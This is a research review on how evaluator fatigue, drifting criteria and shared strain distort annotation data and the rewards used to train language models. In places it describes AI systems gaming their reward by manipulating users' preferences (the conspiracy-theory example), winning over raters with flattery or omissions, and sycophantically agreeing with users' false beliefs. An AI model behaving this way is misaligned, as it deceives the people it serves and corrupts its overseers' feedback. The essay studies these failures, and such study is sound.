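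### The first, the latest or the reconsidered judgment

If a developer rejects an answer at ten o'clock and would accept it at half past, someone has to decide which judgment counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this question for AI systems that can influence people's preferences. Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions:

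R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The same action can earn different rewards under different values of θ, and the formula doesn't determine which value to use.

Suppose an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He would rate this at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same content at +100. The best strategy for the system depends on whose ratings count:

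- **Bob's initial preferences:** The system never shows him conspiracy theories. But if it learned his preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing them even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.
- **His preferences at each moment:** The first item costs 100 points and each later one earns 100. After three items the total is +100, so it pays to convert him.
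- **His final preferences:** Even a single item earns 100 points, because the converted Bob is the judge.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback most resembles the last option, because people compare answers after reading them. An answer can then earn a reward by winning over the evaluator with flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of information. Training a system to consider only the immediate reward doesn't fully solve the problem, since clickbait earns its reward before it does harm.

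Using the developers' first judgment on the proper-noun rule would enforce a standard they now consider too strict, while using their latest would accept "most" even if they had merely become used to the model's mistakes. It seems better to have them reconsider after looking at old and new outputs again. Relying on that judgment is close to what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, a single standard that someone has chosen as correct. But someone must decide what makes a judgment trustworthy, and the outputs may have influenced the reconsidered judgment too.

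Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal allows only behavior that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, this would prevent the system from doing anything. A similar rule for the developers would accept only answers that pass both the old and the new criterion, which would mean going back to "all."

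No single rule is likely to settle this for every task. If the goal is to please one person, their latest considered judgment is a sensible default. If a mistake could harm other people, evaluators should have a reason for relaxing the standard that doesn't depend on how often the model fails to meet it.

### When the outputs set the standard

The developers who switched from "all" to "most" may have realized that their rule was needlessly strict, or they may have begun to see a common mistake as normal. Their grades would look the same either way. In the second case, lenient grades in an optimization loop would lead to more outputs with the same mistake, making it seem even more normal.

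Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ask whether such changes are criteria drift or a kind of overfitting, in which the criteria fit a few outputs too closely. They recruited ten experts (dietitians and math teachers) and ten people who had received help with diet or math. Each person wrote criteria after reading only a prompt, then revised or added to them after seeing three answers. Five language models did the same.

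Some of the changes were clearly useful. When an answer about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a rule against them. Other changes followed the style of the answers. The experts had written no criteria about visual formatting beforehand, but afterward the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8. One expert now required a bulleted list of foods. The language models were especially likely to turn features of the answers into criteria and did not add criteria for what was missing.

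No group spent the extra time thinking without seeing any answers, so a second look alone may explain some of the additions. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether the later criteria led to better evaluations.

The change in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) looks more like a decline in judgment. Over three rounds of evaluating language models, as the tasks became denser, people relied more on surface cues and let well-written but wrong answers pass. The tasks and rating forms also changed between rounds, so the study can't isolate the effect of time or fatigue.

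Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system and without it. Researchers could make a similar comparison for evaluators by having two groups each grade outputs from a different model, then having both grade the same mix of outputs from the two models. If each group were more lenient toward the typical mistakes of the model it knew, familiarity would probably be shaping its standard. If both groups' standards changed in the same way, they would more likely have learned something about the task.

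### Regrading, separate grades and early samples

When a criterion changes, the simplest remedy is to regrade the earlier outputs. Suppose a developer grades 20 answers that each name three entities. At first the developer requires all three names to be proper nouns, but halfway through starts requiring only most of them to be. Six answers contain exactly two proper nouns, three in each half, so the developer gives the three early ones a thumbs down and the three later ones a thumbs up. A check that counts proper nouns must grade all six the same way, so it can match at most 17 of the 20 grades. Regrading the three early answers removes the conflict. Giving recent grades more weight would take less work, but it would favor the new standard without anyone reviewing that standard. Mixed criteria can cause similar errors in a language model's reward.

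A thumbs down doesn't show which criterion an answer failed, so the developer would have to reread every early rejection to find those three. Separate grades for each criterion would identify them. Four of the nine developers wanted to grade this way, and three found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind at once. But grading 20 answers on seven criteria takes 140 judgments instead of 20, which could cause fatigue. It makes sense to check length and format with code and ask people only about criteria that need judgment. Even then, the grades may not be independent. Oliveira and colleagues found that evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness and relevance.

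Looking at a sample of outputs before choosing criteria can prevent some of the changes. Two developers who graded a few outputs first found this very useful, and another, who hadn't done so, said everyone should have to look at 20 first. But people who graded first still refined their criteria later.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend the opposite order for experts, who should write criteria from the prompt alone and then, if resources allow, review the outputs. To combine the two approaches, an evaluator could save a first list, look at outputs from several models, and write down a reason for each change to the list. The first list would record what they wanted before any model could influence them, and seeing several models would make them less likely to mistake one model's way of doing the task for the normal way.

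*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a program that scores texts such as essays and patient records and automates much of the regrading. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of texts and gives its reasons, and Attune derives criteria from them. Attune then assigns scores that conflict with as few of the comparisons as possible. If a person edits a scoring rule or moves a text to a different score, the program rescores the whole set and can show what changed. A developer could use this to see which rejected answers would pass under "most" before adopting the new rule.

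In tests on three sets of texts, Attune matched expert scores more often than a language model with an optimized prompt. For example, when both received the experts' scoring guidelines, Attune gave the correct score to 58% of essays, compared with 41% for the prompted model. Because the expert scores were fixed, the tests show that Attune can apply a standard but not whether it can handle one that changes.

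Eight experts also used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. They rarely returned to the criteria after first checking them, which seems to contradict the EvalGen results. But they continued to change how the criteria affected the scores. One asked for less emphasis on the number of relevant examples in an essay and more on persuasive reasoning. Their standards may have kept changing even though the list of criteria stayed nearly the same. They were also scoring a fixed set of texts, so they saw no new kinds of output that might have led them to reconsider.

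Attune derives criteria only from features it finds in the texts, so a person has to notice anything that is missing from all of them. The experts also scored three to eight texts themselves, and Attune used these scores to track its accuracy. If an expert's standard changes, those scores become outdated, and an improvement can look like a loss of accuracy. With so few texts, the expert can easily rescore them after each major change.

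## A seven-batch labeling campaign with falling agreement

Shankar and colleagues saw developers change their criteria within 40 minutes. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer campaign. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, from mid-March to late May. Their agreement fell sharply. The labeling software recorded the time of every answer, which helps narrow down the reasons for the decline.

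The labels were used to train and test sentiment classifiers, not a reward model. The researchers had collected the tweets beforehand, so the students' answers didn't affect which tweets came next. This makes the campaign easier to interpret than an optimization loop.

The evaluators were native speakers studying African languages. They practiced on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labeled seven batches of 500. They labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. According to the paper, the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels.

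### How the overall score hid the decline

Abdulmumin and colleagues use Randolph's version of kappa, which assumes that chance would produce every label equally often. With five labels, chance agreement is always 20%:

kappa = (observed agreement − 0.20) / 0.80

In the first batch, kappa was 0.92, which means two evaluators gave the same label about 94% of the time. By the seventh, it had fallen to 0.60, or 68% agreement. Unlike Cohen's kappa, this version can't fall just because one label becomes more common, so the evaluators really did disagree more.

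The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole campaign was still 0.76, just above the usual threshold of 0.75 for "excellent," because the first four batches averaged about 0.86, which offset an average of about 0.62 in the last three. Even 0.76 somewhat overstates the agreement, because the evaluators seldom settled on "mixed" or "indeterminate." With only the other three labels, chance agreement would be 33%, and the same answers would give a kappa of about 0.71.

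An earlier project, *NaijaSenti* (2022), plotted agreement over thirty batches of 1,000 tweets in three languages and also reported a drop. Without such a plot, a team might never notice that its last batches are much less reliable than its first.

Batch averages can hide a decline too. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three evaluators looked for arguments with unstated premises. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.02 in the first training set to 0.45 in the third as the guidelines improved. But the team discovered only when it reviewed the labels afterward that one evaluator's work had been inconsistent, particularly toward the end of each set. Comparing the first and last hundred items of every batch might have revealed the problem sooner.

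### Were the later tweets harder?

Abdulmumin and colleagues checked two possible signs that a tweet was hard to label, its language and its length. A language-identification program rated some tweets as more likely to be in another language, usually the closely related Northern Sotho. Kappa for these was 0.757, the same as for clearly Setswana tweets. Kappa fell only slightly with length, from 0.77 for the shortest tweets to 0.73 for the longest.

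These results rule out two explanations, but neither measure captures irony, which may be the main difficulty. When two evaluators disagreed, one had usually chosen "negative" and the other "neutral" (1,448 times, compared with 420 for "positive" and "neutral"). Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and an explicit criticism was negative, but Setswana political commentary often criticizes indirectly. If the later batches contained more indirect criticism, agreement would fall even among alert evaluators.

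The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how these disagreements changed. According to one passage, confusion between negative and neutral grew in the later batches. According to another, it was stable and confusion increased across all pairs of labels. Growing disagreement over one boundary would suggest that the evaluators had begun to interpret it differently, while more disagreement of every kind would suggest carelessness. The paper's charts compare raw counts from 1,565 early tweets and 2,000 late ones, so the later counts would be about 28% higher even if the rate of confusion had not changed.

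### Longer runs of the same label

If a tired evaluator falls back on a default answer, runs of the same label should get longer. The average run grew from 1.4 to 1.5 tweets early in the campaign to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three evaluators, who also produced more runs of five or more tweets from the fifth batch onward, when agreement was falling most.

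Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that the two were labeling on autopilot. But run length also depends on how common each label is. If the tweets come in random order, a careful evaluator's average run will be

average run = 1 / (1 − chance that two random labels match)

In the final data set, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Two random labels match 38% of the time, so the average run of identical labels should be about 1.6. A batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets would raise that average to 1.85 even if the annotators were just as careful.

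All three evaluators labeled the same tweets, so a change in the tweets should have lengthened everyone's runs by a similar amount. The third evaluator's weaker trend suggests that something changed in how the other two labeled. They may have stopped paying attention or carefully decided that more of the tweets were neutral.

The paper's proposed alert for average runs above 1.8 would flag a careful evaluator working on the mostly neutral batch. A better method is to shuffle each evaluator's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones. This corrects for the mix of labels, though tweets about the same event could still produce long runs if they appeared together.

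### Faster work without worse labels

The evaluators also sped up, with the typical time between answers falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The timing suggests that hurrying didn't cause the disagreements. The biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and the pace had already leveled off when agreement dropped most.

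Individual tweets show no connection either. The evaluators spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about. Hurrying could still be harmful, because people answer quickly both when a tweet is easy and when they are careless, and the two effects could cancel out. Some statistical models use response times to estimate how sure a person was, but the time between two answers may also include interruptions, such as a phone call.

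In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) show that annotators can work faster and change their labels while still doing good work. They asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. By then, the average time per text had fallen from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. People kept only about 65% of their earlier technique labels and rated the workload about a fifth higher.

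If these were signs of fatigue, the second set of labels should have been worse. But a language model given 30 of the relabeled texts as examples did slightly better than one given the same texts with their original labels, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of growing competence. However, they tested the model on labels that the same people had produced during the two weeks in between, so the later examples may have helped only because they followed the conventions these people had developed by then.

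A steady pace doesn't prove attention either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, and the researchers plotted their times to check for fatigue. They kept the answers of one unusually fast evaluator, partly because this person's pace was consistent. They acknowledge that such checks reduce but don't eliminate the concern about careless answers. In the Setswana campaign, agreement fell most while the pace was steady.

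### Labels given within the same minute

The paper's main finding concerns the time between the first and last evaluator's answer to the same tweet.

| Time between first and last answer | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases alike. They recommend that all evaluators finish each batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label the tweets together in online sessions. They also expect that agreement on the same tweets would have been much higher under a better schedule.

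That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the later batches also had the longest delays. The average delay was less than a day in the first two batches and more than twenty days in the seventh. The last four batches had an average kappa of about 0.67. If most of the tweets in the bottom row came from these batches, their kappa of 0.65 is roughly what we would expect from the batch alone. Fatigue, boredom, different tweets or anything else that changed during the campaign could be responsible.

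The students' exams are one possible cause of the falling agreement. The first three batches fell during normal lectures, the fifth coincided with tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparations for the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that academic pressure made the students spread out their work, which lowered agreement. But a student with an exam the next morning may also read tweets less carefully, in which case a 48-hour deadline could make the labels worse.

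The batch explains the top row less well, since a kappa of 0.98 is higher than even the first batch's 0.92. But people's criteria seem unlikely to have changed within an hour, and agreement was no lower after several hours than after several minutes, so something else probably set these 901 tweets apart.

The number of tweets in each row suggests that the students moved through hundreds of tweets in step, perhaps sitting in the same room. If they had worked independently, many tweets should have fallen in the second row, which has only 120. Even if all three had started together, a student who took one second longer per tweet than the others would have been a minute behind after 60 tweets and more than eight minutes behind by the end of a batch. The students couldn't see each other's labels on the screen, but they could have discussed the tweets, though the timestamps can't show whether they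 did. If they did, the 0.98 partly measures how often they settled on a common answer, and shared sessions could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Abdulmumin and colleagues have published the timestamps, so other researchers could compare tweets with short and long delays within the same batch. This would control for differences between batches, but not for differences in the annotators' circumstances, such as whether they had an exam the next day. A stronger test would randomly split every batch in half and have annotators label one half at the same time, without discussion, and the other half on separate days.

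### Asking the same person twice

The Setswana campaign had no hidden repeats, so it is impossible to tell which evaluators changed. Evaluators labeled each tweet separately, so their labels also cannot reveal contradictions as cycles, the way pairwise choices can.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues did use hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). They studied the phrase "rather than" in papers about language technology, where it has become about seven times as common since 2019. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses as legitimate, annoying, unsure or garbled text. They worked in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers the uses came from. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, giving each evaluator 80 repeats.

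| | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Same label again | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| Changed from "legitimate" to "unsure" | 7 | 3 |
| Changed from "unsure" to "legitimate" | 4 | 8 |

The first evaluator changed labels to "annoying" about as often as from it, as we would expect if some cases are close calls. If the evaluator had steadily lost patience, many more labels would have changed to "annoying." The evaluator felt that the phrase became more irritating with repetition, yet labeled 11.5% of the uses from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. How tired or annoyed people feel is therefore an unreliable guide to whether their labels have changed.

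The second evaluator's rate rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second but was flat within each. The repeats could hardly have detected this, because they compared early and late answers from the same batch. Even if the 40 items from the first batch had reappeared in the second, a rise of 4.4 percentage points would have changed only about two answers. The rise is also barely large enough to distinguish from chance. It could reflect a different mood on the second day, a lasting change of standard, or what the evaluator learned from the analysis of the first batch, done between the two.

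*Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a single evaluator who marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, whose recurring formulas serve as natural repeats. Without a record of earlier decisions, the evaluator labeled these formulas the same way at least 99% of the time, even weeks or months apart. The paper treats this as an upper limit because repeated formulas are the easiest passages to label consistently.

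Unusually high consistency can be suspicious. In the study of Sumerian myths, Shvets also had language models repeat the task. Unlike the human expert, they tended to start each label at the same place every time. Shvets suggests using this difference to check whether supposedly human labels came from a model, though a pattern seen in one expert is not enough to accuse anyone.

### What each warning sign can miss

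The table shows what to expect from each signal if only one thing changes at a time. It assumes the hidden repeats come from earlier batches.

| What changes | Agreement by batch | Run length | Speed | Hidden repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator becomes careless | Falls | Little change | Often faster | More changes, in both directions |
| One evaluator overuses a default label | Falls | Longer | Often faster | Changes toward that label |
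| One evaluator changes criteria | Falls | Depends on the new mix of labels | Little change | Changes in one direction |
| All change criteria in the same way | Little change | Depends on the new mix of labels | Little change | The same changes from everyone |
| Later tweets are harder | Falls | Little change | Often slower | Few changes |

Agreement is least useful when all the evaluators' standards change. Suppose a fifth of the tweets are indirect complaints, and all three evaluators call them negative at first. Later, one evaluator after another starts calling them neutral. The evaluators agree on all the other tweets.

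| Evaluators who have switched | Kappa | Majority label for indirect complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Negative |
| 1 | 0.83 | Negative |
| 2 | 0.83 | Neutral |
| 3 | 1.00 | Neutral |

Kappa stays the same when the second evaluator switches, even though the final labels change at that point. Once the third switches, agreement is perfect again, but the labels in the data set now follow two incompatible definitions of "negative." If all three worked side by side and switched on the same day, kappa would never drop, so simultaneous work could hide a change of standard instead of preventing it.

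Something similar can happen with real evaluators. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either person's new scores correlated with their own original ones. Some convergence was likely because the two had originally scored some of these texts very differently. Still, a team that looked only at their agreement wouldn't have known how much both had changed.

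Hidden repeats would reveal the switch on indirect complaints. Forty randomly chosen tweets from the first batch would include about eight such complaints, and every evaluator who had switched would change all eight from negative to neutral. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time. At nine seconds per tweet, the check would take each evaluator six minutes per batch. It wouldn't show whether the new definition is better, so the team would have to discuss the changed tweets and, if it adopted the new definition, relabel the older batches.

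## How tired or changed judgments distort a language model's reward

The Setswana labels went straight into a data set. In language model training, a judgment also affects the reward model and, through it, the policy. An error in the judgment may shrink or grow at either stage, depending mainly on whether it is random or consistent.

The calculations below assume that the reward model fits the recorded choices exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is then the logarithm of the odds:

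score gap = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

If 90% prefer A, the gap is ln(90 ÷ 10), or 2.20.

### Random answers shrink the gaps

Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 90% of the time when alert, but fatigue makes 40% of their answers random. The recorded share preferring A is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%, and the reward gap between A and B falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, so training still pushes the policy in the right direction.

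Random answers do more damage if evaluators give them only in late comparisons between the best outputs. Suppose that fresh evaluators teach the reward model early on to subtract 1.5 points for an awkward layout. Later, tired evaluators compare good answers with excellent ones, and the reward model learns a difference of only 1.05 points instead of the true 2.20. An excellent answer with an awkward layout should beat a good, tidy one by 0.70 points, but it loses by 0.45. If the random answers had affected both kinds of comparison equally, the reward model would subtract only 0.80 points for the layout, and the excellent answer would still win. Harder late comparisons can shrink the learned gap between good and excellent answers in the same way, as may have happened with the walking robots.

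Most open preference data sets have only one label per pair, according to Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They calculate that estimating a 90% preference to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 35 labels. If random answers lower the measured preference to 74%, the same formula requires about twice as many. Those extra labels would only confirm the 74%, and a team would also need to know how many answers were random to recover the original 90%. Repeating some pairs without telling evaluators could help, because two independent answers to the same pair match 82% of the time at a 90% preference and 62% at 74%.

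Evaluators who often change their judgments aren't necessarily tired, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI answers again after three days and favored the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4, which doesn't get tired, judge 512 pairs twelve times each. It made the same choice all twelve times on fewer than 40% of the pairs with the smallest predicted score gaps and on more than half of those with the largest.

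### A small habit can dominate the policy

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. In one of every six comparisons, a tired evaluator picks the longer answer without reading either. In the rest, they choose each answer half the time. The longer answer wins 58% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.34 higher.

The effect on the policy depends on how hard training pushes for reward. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL coefficient, λ, sets the size of the penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by

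e^(score gap ÷ λ)

With λ at 1, the factor is 1.4, and a model that started by choosing the longer answer half the time ends up choosing it 58% of the time, which matches the evaluators' rate. With λ at 0.1, the factor is about 29 and the share rises to 97%, and even a model that started at 10% ends up at 76%.

By the same arithmetic, random choices by evaluators do less harm. With a gap of 1.05 and λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 35,000, so the model gives that answer almost every time despite the coin flips. A habit can reverse a close preference. If alert evaluators would choose the shorter answer 55% of the time, the habit lowers its share to 46%. Training then multiplies the longer answer's odds by about 5, whereas training on alert evaluators' choices would have divided them by about 7. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, so the figures show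 the direction of the effect better than its size.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For any behavior that an answer either has or lacks, they show that

change in its share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) ÷ Z

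Here p is the behavior's share before training. M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(score ÷ λ) among answers with and without the behavior, and Z is the average over all answers. Training therefore makes a behavior more common if M₁ is larger than M₀. The share after training also depends on p. If only one answer in a thousand was long before training, the factor of 29 raises that to just under 3%.

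Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Whether weak optimization favors agreeing or correcting depends on the average log-odds in these comparisons, which can differ from the majority's choice. If evaluators favor the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons and the correcting answer 95% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds slightly favor correction. Similarly, a few emphatic rejections of padded answers could outweigh a mild habit of choosing longer ones. Under strong optimization, a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average.

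They tested the theory on factual questions in which a user hints at a wrong answer, generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Having a model write more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others. This is good evidence that optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward, but it doesn't show whether evaluators caused the bias or whether they were tired.

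Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing the behavior. In the length example, this penalty would cancel the bonus of 0.34. They haven't trained a model with this correction, and using it requires knowing which habit to look for. A team that penalized all long answers would also penalize the ones that evaluators had read and preferred for their detail.

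### Reversed criteria look like indifference

Suppose evaluators choose the more detailed answer 88% of the time in the first half of a campaign and the more concise one 88% of the time in the second. Each kind of answer wins half of the comparisons overall, so the fitted reward gap between them is zero. The evaluators had a clear preference in each half, but the gap is the same as if they had never cared about detail.

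If the evaluators change their minds three-quarters of the way through, the detailed answer still wins 69% of all comparisons and gets a bonus of 0.80. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies its odds by about 3,000, so the policy almost always writes it, even though every evaluator now prefers the concise answer.

Dated labels would allow a separate model to be fitted to each period. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) took a similar approach with 404 people who, over at least three sessions each, judged moral scenarios involving patients. The further apart two of a person's sessions were, the less the models fitted to those sessions agreed. Random errors alone would lower agreement equally at any interval, so some of the change was probably gradual.

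Collecting more labels reduces only the error that comes from chance. With 100 labels, a recorded share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the 58% for longer answers could reflect no real preference. With 10,000 labels, the margin falls to 1 point, and the data would strongly suggest that people prefer longer answers, even though the evaluators chose them only to save themselves some reading.

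### When evaluators work under the same strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful work could change many evaluators' judgments in the same direction. In the paper's version of the Bradley-Terry model, the scores of both answers depend on the evaluator's state, which includes mood, attention and the ability to cope.

The reward model learns from judgments averaged over all the states people worked in. If a fraction f of the judgments come from people under strain, and strain changes their preference by δ, the average changes by f × δ. In one example, strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the preference for one kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that kind of answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the score gap. With λ at 0.1, training more than triples the odds of that kind of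 answer.

One hypothesis is that evaluators who spend a long time with distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Evaluators at the same vendor may see similar material and have the same quotas, so their preferences could change together.

Agreement checks can miss a change that all evaluators share, as with the indirect complaints in Setswana. Here, agreement could even rise. If everyone picks the comforting answer half the time at first and 80% of the time later, two people judging independently would agree on 50% of pairs at first and 68% later. Testing the reward model on new labels wouldn't help either if the people supplying them were under the same strain.

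Shared conditions also make a bias harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research:

effective number of evaluators = N ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of evaluators, n is the size of each group working under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of evaluators is only about 48. The margin of error for a share near 50% grows from 3 percentage points to 14, which is enough to hide a 3-point bias. The bias would be just as large if the evaluators were independent. The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has measured it among preference evaluators.

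The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

1. Evaluators increasingly prefer unconditional comfort the longer they work with distressing material.
2. Trained models show this style mainly when users mention trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of evaluators differ most on such emotional prompts.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models spend much more of their answer on comfort than on advice or resources.
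5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

The prediction about evaluators is the most important to test, but testing it requires data that companies keep private. The predictions about models could come true for other reasons, such as a company deliberately training its chatbot to be warm.

The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases. It would collect at least five answers per prompt and measure, for example, how early comfort appears and how much advice follows. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented language model. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training, so the pilot can test the measurements but can't show how strain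 affects human evaluators.

The hypothesis is plausible, but most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has tested the hypothesis directly on preference labels. A convincing experiment would randomly assign evaluators distressing or neutral material, then have both groups compare the same answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose controlled studies of stress, which they say would need ethical review. A gentler study would repeat a few neutral comparisons before and after evaluators' normal shifts, but it couldn't separate distress from ordinary tiredness.

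There is also little direct evidence about fatigue in preference labeling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked annotation quality over long sessions of side-by-side comparisons. Quality declined less when evaluators could express hesitation than when they simply chose between two answers. Only five evaluators used each format, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

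### Harsher verdicts on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of a shared change in real preference labels comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. The table shows the trends for 2024, when people cast most of the votes.

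| Verdict on the same pair of models | Average share | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.2% | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.5% | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.3% | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, when voters pick a winner | 66.5% | 0.00 |

Voters rejected both answers more and more often, but when they chose a winner, they favored the stronger model as often as before. Carelessness would have pushed that rate toward 50%. Fatigue from voting is also an unlikely cause, because the later people joined, the more likely they were to reject both answers on their first recorded vote. People who kept voting for at least a month also became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues think that better models had raised everyone's expectations.

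The effect on a reward model depends on the type of label. If the reward model is trained only on choices between two answers, a higher standard for both largely cancels out. A reward model trained on verdicts such as "acceptable" would mix old and new standards. An average model on the site in August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often in the two months (20.6% and 19.4%). Someone judging by those rejections alone would conclude that the models had hardly improved.

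The evidence for stable choices is weaker for 2023, when the stronger model's share fell during the first few months, though there were few votes. The published record also lacks the text of the prompts. Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, topic and difficulty, but people may still have asked harder questions in ways these measures missed. A steady overall share can also hide changes that cancel out, such as a growing preference for short answers that helps some strong models and hurts others.

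### What the 18.6% figure measures

Removing unreliable evaluators is one possible remedy, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful).

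Ghafouri and colleagues filtered the evaluators as follows:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. Only unanimous classifications counted.
2. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, the researchers measured how much the ratings varied. They divided this by the variation they would expect if they had grouped that person's ratings at random.
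3. They split the evaluators at the median of this ratio into a more consistent half and a less consistent half.
4. They drew samples of five evaluators and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the boundary for "harmful."

The more consistent half of the evaluators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The paper's appendix lists 17 changed verdicts with samples from that half and 11 with samples from the other half, but doesn't give the total number of prompts. If the total was 150, then 17 is 11.3% and the two counts together are 18.7%. The published figure may therefore include verdicts that changed when only the less consistent evaluators were kept. If so, filtering out those evaluators changed fewer verdicts than reported.

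A bigger problem is that nobody rated the same prompt twice. Suppose one person gives 10 to a question about recognizing signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods, while another gives 80 to both. The first person scores as less consistent by this measure, even though they may have read more carefully. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous, so varied ratings within a theme are often appropriate. The more consistent half may have included more people who considered a whole topic dangerous.

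The result shows that a verdict based on five people can depend heavily on who they are, but not that tired or careless evaluators distorted the labels. People rated prompts, not a model's answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of such filtering on reward models is still unknown.

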